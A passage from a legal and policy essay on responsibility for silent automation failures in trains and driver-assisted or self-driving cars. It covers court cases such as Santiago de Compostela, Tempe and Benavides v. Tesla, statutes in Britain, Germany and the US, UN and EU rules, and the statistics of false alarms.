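Some older decisions that the Kansas Court of Appeals discussed suggest that judges may have little sympathy for drivers who say they had no choice. In *Kettering v. Greene* (1966), the brakes of a city bus in Ohio failed without warning and its driver ran a stop sign. An appeal court excused him, partly because maintaining the brakes was not his job, but Ohio's supreme court restored the conviction, holding that brake failure was no excuse. In a Kansas case, a man with a suspended licence claimed that he had driven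 at the sheriff's request, and the state's supreme court answered that the law made no exceptions. A Connecticut court, however, excused a speeding driver in *State v. Weller* (1967) because a spring in his throttle had broken through no fault of his.

None of those cases involved automation. They also concerned minor offences for which most of the courts did not require proof of fault, so they are a poor guide to a manslaughter trial. Lawmakers can also depart from the principle that a driver cannot delegate his duties, as Britain has legislated to do for users of authorised self-driving cars.

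### Southall, 1997

After a fatal crash, prosecutors can also consider charging the organisation the operator works for. On 19 September 1997, a Great Western Trains express from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died.

Neither of the express's two protection systems was in use. The Automatic Warning System sounds a horn in the cab as a train approaches a signal at caution or danger, and applies the brakes if the driver does not acknowledge the horn. Staff had isolated it because of a fault. Automatic Train Protection could have stopped the express before it reached the freight train, but it was switched off.

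The driver knew that the warning system was isolated, so this was not a silent failure. He had to drive without automation that normally helped him, which is almost the opposite of being required to use it. Knowing that the horn would not sound was no substitute for hearing it at the right moment. He passed two caution signals without slowing down and reacted to the red signal too late to stop.

Prosecutors charged the driver and the company with manslaughter. In 1999 the judge ruled that the company could be guilty only if an identifiable person senior enough to represent it was also guilty, and prosecutors had charged no such person. The company admitted breaking health and safety law, and the judge fined it £1.5 million. Prosecutors then dropped the case against the driver.

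No jury therefore decided how far the missing systems excused the driver. The later public inquiry under John Uff criticised the driver for failing to respond to the signals and the company for failing to maintain the warning system. The manslaughter case against the company collapsed because of a rule on corporate manslaughter that Parliament replaced in 2007, so we can infer little from it about how much the company was to blame.

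### Santiago de Compostela, 2013

On 24 July 2013, a Spanish express train entered a curve at Angrois, just outside Santiago de Compostela, at about 200 km/h, where the limit was 80 km/h. The derailment killed 80 people and injured 144 (Bustos, 2026, *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*). The driver, Francisco Garzón, had been on the phone to the train's guard for 100 seconds, while the train travelled about 5.5 kilometres.

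The line had ERTMS, a European protection system that continuously monitors a train's speed and brakes it if it goes too fast. But Renfe, which ran the train, had turned off the onboard equipment on this class of train in June 2012 because faults were causing unwanted stops and delays. Adif approved this for a month at first, and the equipment was still off when the train derailed. That left an older system, ASFA. A witness told an inquiry by the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, that ASFA warns drivers and checks speed only near certain signals.

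No automatic system checked a train's speed at the curve. Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* reports that contractors had identified the curve as a derailment risk and recommended extending ERTMS to cover it. Garzón could not restore either form of protection from his cab, and he alone had to slow the train from 200 km/h.

In 2024 a court convicted both Garzón and Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's former head of traffic safety. According to Crónica Económica, the judge found that each had increased a risk he was obliged and able to prevent. The guard's call was about passengers getting off at a later station and was not urgent, and Garzón had answered it without taking the basic precaution of checking where he was. He then lost track of his position and missed signs that the curve was close.

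In a final judgment on 23 January 2026, the Provincial Court of A Coruña acquitted Cortabitarte by two judges to one and upheld Garzón's sentence of two and a half years. According to Bustos, the majority found that no Spanish or European rule at the time clearly required a further study of the risk. They also found that the prosecution had not shown with near-certainty that such a study would have led the railway to restore ERTMS and so prevented the crash. They wanted to avoid using hindsight to judge decisions made in 2011. The dissenting judge, Marta Canales Gantes, argued that European standards did require a risk assessment before the line opened, and that omitting it had left the whole burden on the driver.

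The majority's point about causation is reasonable, but it favours people who make decisions long before a crash. To convict the driver, a court had to be sure only that the train would have stayed on the track if he had braked in time. The case against the official depended on more events. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proper study had a 90 per cent chance of identifying the curve as a danger, the railway then had a 90 per cent chance of acting on it, and the new protection had a 95 per cent chance of preventing the derailment. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77 per cent. That would probably be enough to win a civil claim, but it is well short of near-certainty.

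The courts also seem to have held the two men to different standards. They judged the driver by what a careful professional would have done, but the majority acquitted the official largely because no rule required him to do more. The dissent looks stronger on this point, since contractors had already identified the curve as a risk.

Civil liability did not fall on the driver alone. Renfe and its insurer face more than €22 million in compensation.

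### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel. Uber employed her to let the automated system drive and to intervene if it went wrong, though she could brake or steer at any time.

According to the NTSB's 2019 investigation report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was less than four metres from her. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking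 so that it would not interfere while the test system was driving.

The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a driver to use, so this was effectively a silent failure. The road ahead also gave evidence of the danger, but the NTSB found that Vasquez's phone had distracted her throughout the drive. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

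The criminal case reflected only part of this finding. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis to charge the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Because of the plea, no jury considered whether Uber's decisions reduced the operator's blame. An attentive driver would have had a real chance of avoiding Herzberg, so it is hard to excuse the operator entirely. But Uber's system was designed to rely on one person's constant attention, and the company had removed a second operator who might have noticed when that attention lapsed.

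### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee still had to supervise it. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

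Nobody required McGee to use Autopilot. According to the owner's manual, drivers should use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but he could still turn it on along a two-lane rural road. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit on that road.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that the two sides accepted before the trial. About 66 seconds before the crash, a message told McGee that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The car later detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn him of them or brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut down with a visual alert and gave no reason. (Elsewhere the order states that McGee received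 no alerts after the first message.)

Even a driver watching the screen could not have stopped in 1.65 seconds. At 62 mph the car covered about 150 feet in that time, and firm braking on a dry road takes about 180 feet, even with an instant reaction. But McGee accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which would have given him about nine seconds to start braking. He also said he knew it was his job to react to stop signs, though he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

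This evidence explains why both sides agreed that McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds before it happened. The case against Tesla depended on what had happened earlier. When a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, the car recorded a "strikeout" and turned Autopilot off, but the driver could turn it back on by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, one of them on the journey that ended in the crash. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but had not given him more training or significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

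Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, having settled separately with McGee. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, which implies total losses of roughly $130 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so the headline figure of $243 million is a misleading guide to how it divided responsibility for the crash.

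### The appeal over Tesla's share

Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness was the only cause. The plaintiffs' experts had said Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 had all these features, and that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

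In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argued that Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the product was made. They added that designing cars to brake for objects outside the lane could make them brake for dangers that were not there, and other vehicles might run into them. They also warned that such verdicts would deter manufacturers from introducing safety features.

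The objection to automatic braking is serious, but it does not address the complaint about strikeouts. Tesla could already turn Autopilot off for an inattentive driver and could presumably have made the interruption last longer. One of the plaintiffs' experts said that a longer interruption would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla called this speculative. That criticism was partly fair, because the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have looked for his phone in any car. But a driver who has to steer has a strong reason not to look down for long.

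In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In September, the plaintiffs responded that the jury had heard enough to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November, Curley reported that Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

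The appeal could also reduce the award without changing the division of fault. In its motion to the trial judge, Tesla argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the company's share of the compensation, or about $127 million on the present figures.

The plaintiffs' status as bystanders mattered a great deal. Marquette Law School points out that in most American states, a driver whom a jury found 67 per cent responsible would have collected nothing from Tesla. If McGee had been the one injured, Tesla could have paid nothing on the same evidence and percentages. An operator who sues over a failure he should have caught may therefore get no compensation, even if a jury agrees that the manufacturer was partly responsible.

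### Comparing the four crashes

| Crash | Did the operator have to use the system? | Did it give a warning? | Who faced charges or a lawsuit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southall, 1997 | No, he had to drive without it | No, but he knew it was off | Driver and train company | Company fined £1.5 million, driver's case dropped |
| Santiago, 2013 | No, the railway had turned off ERTMS | No automatic check of speed at the curve | Driver and safety official | Driver sentenced to two and a half years, official acquitted on appeal |
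| Tempe, 2018 | Yes, as part of her job | Only 0.2 seconds before impact | Operator, but not the company, faced criminal charges | Operator pleaded guilty and received probation |
| Key Largo, 2019 | No | Not of the obstacles, though a visual alert appeared 1.65 seconds before impact | Tesla, after the driver had settled | 67 per cent to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla, under appeal |

In each crash, the operator missed something they could have seen, and an organisation had left out or disabled protection that might have helped. The only individuals whose convictions stand are the operators in Santiago and Tempe. The organisations paid, or were ordered to pay, fines, damages or settlements. This pattern fits the worry that the person nearest to the machine gets the blame, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a phone had distracted both convicted operators.

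Four cases cannot show which explanation is right. They come from three countries and mix criminal trials with a civil one, in which the plaintiffs needed only to show that their account was more likely than not to be true. The result at Southall depended on a rule about companies, and the result in Tempe depended on a plea. Jurors do not usually explain their percentages of fault. Marquette Law School thought the Tesla verdict suggested that the jurors agreed with the complaints about unsuitable roads and weak monitoring of drivers. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* emphasised that the system had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

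The cases that reach a verdict are also unrepresentative. Many operators die in the crash, as at Shady Grove, at Fort Totten and in both 737 MAX accidents, so no court tries them. Companies can settle the claims they fear most. According to Marquette Law School, Tesla settled just before trial with the family of a driver who had been playing a game on his phone when his car hit a concrete barrier. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found for Tesla.

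Only in the Tempe crash was the operator required to use automation that then failed without useful warning, and that operator was not watching the road. None of the four cases tested how a court would treat an attentive operator who was required to use the system and missed a silent failure. The Eleventh Circuit is unlikely to settle that question, because McGee chose to use Autopilot and was looking for his phone.

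## Statutes and operating rules that divide responsibility

The courts have given little guidance on silent failures, so operators rely mostly on written rules. In the air, at sea and in cars with Level 2 systems, these rules keep the operator responsible for the whole journey. Some newer road laws relieve the driver of part of that responsibility while the car drives itself. The rules differ most over what the operator must do if the system fails without requesting a takeover.

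### Pilots, ships' officers and Level 2 drivers

Under section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft and has final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as necessary, although the regulator can ask for a written report afterwards. The section makes no exception for automation, so if the autopilot fails silently, the pilot has to notice and take over.

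This is fairer than the Washington Metro's rule 3.1, which gave train operators final responsibility without letting them choose how to drive. But authority is of limited use to a pilot who cannot tell what is wrong, as when the Lion Air captain overrode MCAS more than 20 times without knowing what he was overriding.

SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, has a rule on automatic steering, Regulation 24 of Chapter V. In heavy traffic, poor visibility and other hazardous situations, the crew must be able to switch to manual steering immediately, and the officer of the watch must have a qualified helmsman available without delay. The crew must also test the manual steering after using the automatic system for a long time.

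This prepares the crew to take over but does not help them discover that they need to. On the Royal Majesty, the autopilot was steering by false positions, and a helmsman whose officers relied on the same positions would probably have steered just as far off course. The international watchkeeping code does more to help officers discover such a problem, because it requires them to check the ship's course, position and speed often enough to keep to the planned route, using whatever navigational aids they need. It does not specify how often is enough, which is the question Moray raised about complacency.

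For cars, the United Nations rules on "driver control assistance systems" cover Level 2 features. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems assist but never replace the driver, who therefore remains responsible for controlling the car. The stated reason is that only systems at Level 3 and above can handle, without the driver's help, every situation they can reasonably be expected to encounter.

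### The British user-in-charge

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene immediately. A company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for keeping the car up to that standard. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" if she is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it.

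Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, she commits no offence. She still counts as the driver for other purposes, so the Act does not protect her if she is drunk or has no licence.

The protection can end after a transition demand, the British term for a takeover request. The user then has a set period to take control, and when it expires, she becomes responsible for the driving whether or not she has taken over. The government must set requirements to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the period is long enough, that the car drives safely in the meantime, and that it handles the situation safely if she never responds. If the car breaches the last requirement, she keeps her protection for what it does, even though she missed the demand.

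If the car fails silently, it issues no demand and the protection continues. The law on driving offences does not require the user to do anything.

Suppose the user-in-charge looks up, sees the car heading for a motorcyclist and grabs the wheel half a second before the impact. She is now controlling the car, so she is no longer the user-in-charge. The Act still protects her if the collision results from what the car did earlier, unless it also results from her own driving falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. Without this provision, she would have been legally safer doing nothing.

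The drawback of such a clear rule is that the Act, as worded, seems to protect even a user who sees the danger in plenty of time and does nothing. She would deserve blame, although few people would sit still in a car they could see was about to crash.

A defendant who relies on the protection must also prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no transition period had expired. In practice, she must show that the car did not issue a transition demand. The car's own log would be the best evidence. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose joint report of January 2022 recommended the Act, note that UN rules require the date and time of every transition demand to be logged. But if the computer logged a demand and a fault then stopped the alert from reaching the screen and loudspeaker, the log would be evidence against her.

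The Act makes the user responsible for noticing some faults, but only when she switches the feature on. She commits an offence if it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user at that moment that the car's condition made it dangerous to use with the feature on. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car's dangerous state causes a death. A visibly bald tyre would probably count, but a tyre that bursts an hour later because of a hidden flaw would not. It is fair to demand her attention at this point because the car has not yet taken over the driving.

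These protections do not apply to anyone yet. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, in the version revised to 12 June 2026, marks all of Part 1 as not in force, including the power to authorise cars. Nobody can be a user-in-charge without an authorised car. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### "Obvious circumstances" in Germany

Germany's rules have applied since 21 June 2017, according to the law firm Ashurst. Sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act let a driver turn his attention away from the road while an automated system drives, as long as he stays *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. The system must alert him in good time when he has to take over.

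A German driver must also take over immediately, even without a request, if he notices that the conditions for using the system properly no longer hold, or if obvious circumstances should have made him notice, according to Gleiss Lutz, another law firm. A silent failure therefore does not automatically excuse him, though it will excuse a British user-in-charge.

The law does not make clear to whom the circumstances must be obvious. When the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, considered the law, speakers suggested important road signs and bad weather as examples. A driver looking ahead would notice both, but one answering emails could easily miss a sign. If the driver must notice whatever someone watching the road would, he loses much of the freedom the law gives him, while a test based on someone answering emails would cover little beyond what he can feel or hear. The law firm Pinsent Masons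 expects the courts to settle the meaning.

One advantage of the German rule over the British one is that a driver breaches his duty if he sees a flooded road ahead and lets the car continue, even if the car never prompted him to act.

Kansas, whose appeal court upheld Keith Baker's speeding conviction, has since passed a law on cars that drive themselves but may prompt the driver to take over. The *2023 Kansas Statutes* (Kansas Legislature, 2023) require the driver to regain control "when prompted" and do not mention failures without a prompt. They also require the driver to follow the manufacturer's requirements, so an instruction in the owner's manual to respond to evident faults might become a legal duty. That would let the manufacturer partly define its customers' legal responsibility.

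### What UN Regulation 157 requires of the car

UN Regulation 157 is the international technical standard for automated lane keeping, a kind of Level 3 system that drives on motorways. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). In *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes such a system as "in primary control" of the car.

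*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires the car's system to check itself continually and, when it detects a failure, issue a transition demand for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop in its lane, no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. After a severe failure, it may begin at once. The regulation's amendments raised the highest permitted speed from 60 to 130 km/h, at which a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

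UNECE also requires built-in screens to stop showing anything unrelated to driving as soon as the demand begins, but a phone could still distract the driver.

These safeguards depend on the system detecting the fault. If its self-checks miss it, the system issues no demand and performs no manoeuvre. The regulation does not specify what the driver should have done in that case, and it leaves rules on drivers' behaviour to individual countries. If two identical cars failed silently in the same way, one in Germany and one in Britain, only the driver in Germany might therefore have broken a duty to take over, assuming that the British Act was in force and covered the car.

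### A burst tyre and a misreading sensor

SAE International's 2021 definition of Level 3 lies between the British and German rules. Under this definition, the user responds to an "evident" vehicle failure that compels them to take over, even without a request. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) reproduces the definition in an online glossary. The definition has no legal force of its own, but lawmakers and manufacturers can adopt it.

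A burst tyre is evident because the user feels the car lurch even if she is reading. SAE International expects her to turn on the hazard lights and pull onto the nearest hard shoulder.

The Law Commissions thought this was too much to expect of a user. Even attentive drivers often handle a burst tyre badly by braking hard, and the Commissions expected someone who had just looked up from another activity to be more likely to panic. They cited 612 deaths in US crashes involving burst tyres in 2019. That figure is weak evidence, since it does not show how many drivers coped or whether an automated system would have done better. Their stronger argument is that the automated system is already steering when the tyre bursts, while the user still has to find out where the other traffic is.

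A sensor that gives wrong readings is a harder case. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), an earlier edition of the same vocabulary, gives the example of a Level 3 car whose radar can no longer detect objects reliably. The car prompts the user to take over and slows down while continuing to drive for several seconds. This example assumes that the car has detected the radar failure.

If the radar instead reports a clear lane when a lorry has broken down in it, the car drives smoothly, and a user who is not watching the road has no sign of the failure. Under SAE International's definition, she is not expected to notice it, just as she is not expected to notice the missing mirror glass.

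Some sensor faults become evident later. Suppose that a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, and a false reading makes it drift sideways at 0.3 metres a second. After three seconds its wheels reach the lane marking, and the user may feel a rumble if the marking is raised. The user then has only three seconds to look up, understand the failure and steer before the car touches a vehicle of the same width in the middle of the next lane.

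The Law Commissions feared that regulators would base lists of "evident" or "obvious" events on what the system could not do, instead of what an inattentive person could do. Such lists could shift blame for the system's failures onto users, much as Elish warned. The Commissions also objected to rules in France and proposals in Australia that would require users to respond to emergency vehicles, because a user who has a hearing impairment or is playing loud music might not hear the siren.

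The commissioners recommended that a car should qualify as self-driving only if it is safe enough when the user responds only to a clear and timely transition demand. Most of those they consulted agreed. The car does not have to cope with every event, such as a plane landing on the motorway. Britain's motor trade body pointed out that a user should still respond to a small fire inside the car, and the commissioners accepted this because putting out a fire is not driving.

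This standard is stricter for the car than Level 3, which relies on the user to deal with evident failures, so a Level 3 car would not automatically qualify. The standard is less strict than Level 4 because the car may still rely on the user to respond to a demand.

| Rule | Burst tyre, no request | Radar misses a lorry, no request |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules for Level 2 | Driver must respond | Driver must see the lorry and respond |
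| SAE International's Level 3 | User should respond, because the failure is evident | User need not notice |
| German Road Traffic Act | Driver must probably take over | Driver must take over if he notices the problem or it should be obvious |
| Kansas law | Depends on the manufacturer's requirements | Depends on the manufacturer's requirements |
| British Act, once in force | User commits no driving offence by not responding | User commits no driving offence by not responding |

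The British rule deals best with the radar fault, because it does not require the user to detect a fault that the car's own checks missed. With a burst tyre, the choice of rule matters less than has been argued, because a user who feels the car lurch will probably grab the wheel whatever the law requires. Designers therefore have to allow for that reaction.

### Train control failures in the United States

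American railways have detailed rules for driving after a protection system fails. Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train that is about to exceed its speed limit or enter track that it has no permission to use. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024), the law requires it on nearly 59,000 miles of route. If it fails during a journey, the train may continue only at reduced speed. eCFR's *PTC system use and failures*, from a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of the federal regulations, sets these limits as of 8 July 2026:

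| Train and signalling | Maximum speed after a failure |
|---|---|
| Passenger train, with signals that protect each section of track | 59 mph |
| Freight train, with the same signals | 49 mph, or 40 mph with cargo that is poisonous to inhale |
| Any train, with signals in the cab and a separate automatic train control system | 79 mph |
| Any train, with no such signals | 40 mph, or 30 mph with cargo that is poisonous to inhale |

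Someone must report the failure to the railway as soon as safe and practicable. If the faulty equipment is on the train, the train may go no farther than the next place designated for repairing or exchanging that equipment. Where crews receive their movement instructions only through PTC, the railway must keep other trains out of the section ahead. Until it does, the driver must go slowly enough to stop within half the distance he can see, and never faster than 20 mph.

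These rules give the driver a task he is more likely to manage. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so a train slowing at the same rate needs only about 56 per cent as much distance to stop from 59 mph as from 79 mph. But at Southall in 1997, the express continued without its warning system and with no such limit on its speed.

However, the limits help only when somebody knows about the failure. The regulations' definition, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, also covers a system that cuts out on its own. But if PTC keeps running and wrongly permits a train to enter an occupied section, the driver has no reason to slow down. The railway must repair a faulty safety-critical component without undue delay, but it cannot start until someone discovers the fault.

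The rules are also incomplete for announced failures. The speed limits above apply after a train has left its first terminal. A temporary exception covered trains whose PTC would not start before departure, but it expired at the end of 2022. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed changes because its rules did not adequately cover these failures or planned shutdowns for repairs. As of July 2026, the rules still contain only the expired exception.

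### Software defects under the EU directive

Traffic laws and operating rules set the operator's duties, but they do not ensure that an injured person gets compensation from the manufacturer. The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 makes such compensation easier to get. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and the directive expressly covers software and AI. Lawyers disputed whether standalone software counted as a product under the previous directive, from 1985.

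The new directive also helps people who cannot prove what went wrong inside the software. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* highlights its rules on access to evidence and its rebuttable presumptions. These presumptions let a court assume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, unless the defendant disproves it.

If a self-driving car hits a broken-down lorry because its software discarded a correct radar reading, an injured passenger who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant data. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the car was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the car did not meet a mandatory safety requirement designed to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. Driving straight into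 a lorry might count as an obvious malfunction, even if nobody inside the car could have noticed the fault beforehand.

If none of this applies, the passenger may find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to her injury because the technology is so complex. She then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely, and the court will presume it. The manufacturer can rebut that presumption. It also remains liable for defects in updates under its control and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.

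A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Proving this is much harder than showing that the car's self-checks missed the defect. Countries may opt out of this defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

The directive helps injured bystanders more than injured operators. If a defect and an inattentive driver together injure a pedestrian, the driver's fault does not reduce the compensation the manufacturer owes the pedestrian, although national law may let the manufacturer recover a share from the driver. If the driver is injured, a court may reduce or refuse his compensation because of his own fault.

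Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The original text covered products put on the market after 9 December, but a correction changed the date to 8 December, so products first sold on the 9th are included. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into law, twelve more states had drafts, and seven had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

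The drafts also differ. Finland and Sweden propose wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for complex technology, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also apply the directive, but the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

If a country misses the deadline, claimants generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, because a directive binds governments. Until the country implements it, they have to sue under existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

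## The duty to warn and to keep the operator able to act

Manufacturers and employers who rely on an operator to step in also have legal duties, though these are less exact than the rules for operators. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer must give staff the information, training and supervision they need to work safely, so far as is reasonably practicable. Under American law, manufacturers have a duty to warn of foreseeable risks. But under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, they should generally adopt a reasonable, safer design rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk. A sentence in the manual telling drivers to watch the road may therefore not be enough to meet a manufacturer's duty.

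An operator can step in only if he finds out about the failure in time, is paying attention and knows what to do. Alarms, displays, attention monitoring and regular practice can each help with part of this. All of them have drawbacks, and an alarm that sounds too often can make matters worse.

### Self-checks and failure alarms

A self-check can warn the operator of a failure that would otherwise be silent, if it uses data the failure has not corrupted. Many aviation satellite receivers do this. A receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate its position and the time. With a fifth, it can test whether the signals agree and warn the pilot if they do not. With a sixth, it can usually work out which satellite is wrong and ignore it. The test does not catch a fault in the receiver's own calculations, or false signals that agree with one another.

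The NTSB asked for a similar check within weeks of the Fort Totten collision in 2009. It urged the Washington Metro to analyse its track data continuously for trains that had vanished from the data, and to generate alerts that would lead staff to stop or slow other trains. The check works because a train cannot physically disappear between one circuit and the next. But the new alerts would have to stand out from the thousands of track-circuit alarms that controllers already received each week.

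Some failures still get past the safeguards on modern equipment. RAIB has opened a preliminary examination of a "wrong-side" failure of the European Train Control System near Welshpool, in Wales, on 15 September 2026. A wrong-side failure leaves trains less protected instead of stopping them.

A self-check requires installing and maintaining a second sensor or program. Someone also has to make sure the alarm itself works, as Boeing failed to do with the 737 MAX's disagreement alert. False alarms are usually a bigger drawback than this extra equipment and work.

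### Why more alarms may not help

Suppose that a fault occurs on one trip in 10,000. An alarm catches 99 per cent of faults, but also sounds on 1 per cent of trips with no fault. Over a million trips:

| | Trips | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| No fault | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 | 989,902 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, or about one in 100. False alarms occur on only a small share of trips where nothing is wrong, but there are so many of these trips that false alarms far outnumber true ones.

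If *p* is the chance of a fault, *d* the share of faults that the alarm catches and *f* the share of sound trips on which it goes off, the share of alarms that are true is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Making faults rarer lowers the share of alarms that are true. If engineers cut the fault rate to one trip in 100,000 without changing the alarm, only about one alarm in 1,000 is true, so it is reasonable for an operator to have learned to doubt the alarm.

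Adding a second alarm of the same quality can help or hurt, depending on how the designers combine the two. The next table assumes that the alarms make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement, over a million trips | True alarms | False alarms | Missed faults | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 1 | 1 in 102 |
| Two alarms, and either can sound | About 100 | 19,898 | Almost none | 1 in 200 |
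| Two detectors, and both must agree | 98 | 100 | 2 | About 1 in 2 |

Sounding the alarm when either of two detectors picks up a fault catches one more fault than a single detector would, but roughly doubles the false alarms. Sounding it only when both do misses one more fault but removes 99 per cent of the false alarms, which is much better for most operators if the detectors are independent.

People respond less to alarms that are often false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in a laboratory experiment that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Those alarms were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, so the result may not hold for alarms that are true 1 per cent of the time. If it did, operators would act on about one of the 99 true alarms.

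Air traffic controllers seem to do better. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined about 500 real alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more of the true ones. The controllers could check each alert on a radar screen, and checking was worthwhile because just over half the alerts were true.

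### When false alarms are worth bearing

An alarm that is nearly always false still carries information. In the example, the chance of a fault is 1 in 10,000 before the alarm sounds and about 1 in 100 afterwards. Whether the operator should act on a 1 in 100 chance depends on the downsides of acting and how bad the fault could be.

If the operator acts on every alarm, there are (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd*) needless interventions for each fault the alarm catches, or 101 in this case. The alarm is therefore worth having if an unnoticed fault does more than 101 times as much harm as a needless intervention.

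Suppose, using invented figures, that a false alarm on a railway causes a delay costing £2,000, and that one in 50 unnoticed faults leads to a collision costing £50 million. An unnoticed fault then costs £1 million on average, 500 times as much as a false alarm, so the railway should accept the delays.

This result depends on somebody acting on every warning, so it supports an automatic brake, or a firm rule like the one requiring pilots to obey collision-avoidance commands, more than an alarm that leaves the decision to the operator. An employer that installs such an alarm has to accept needless stops. If it complains about the delays they cause, it cannot fairly blame an operator who ignores a true alarm.

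### Britain's Automatic Warning System

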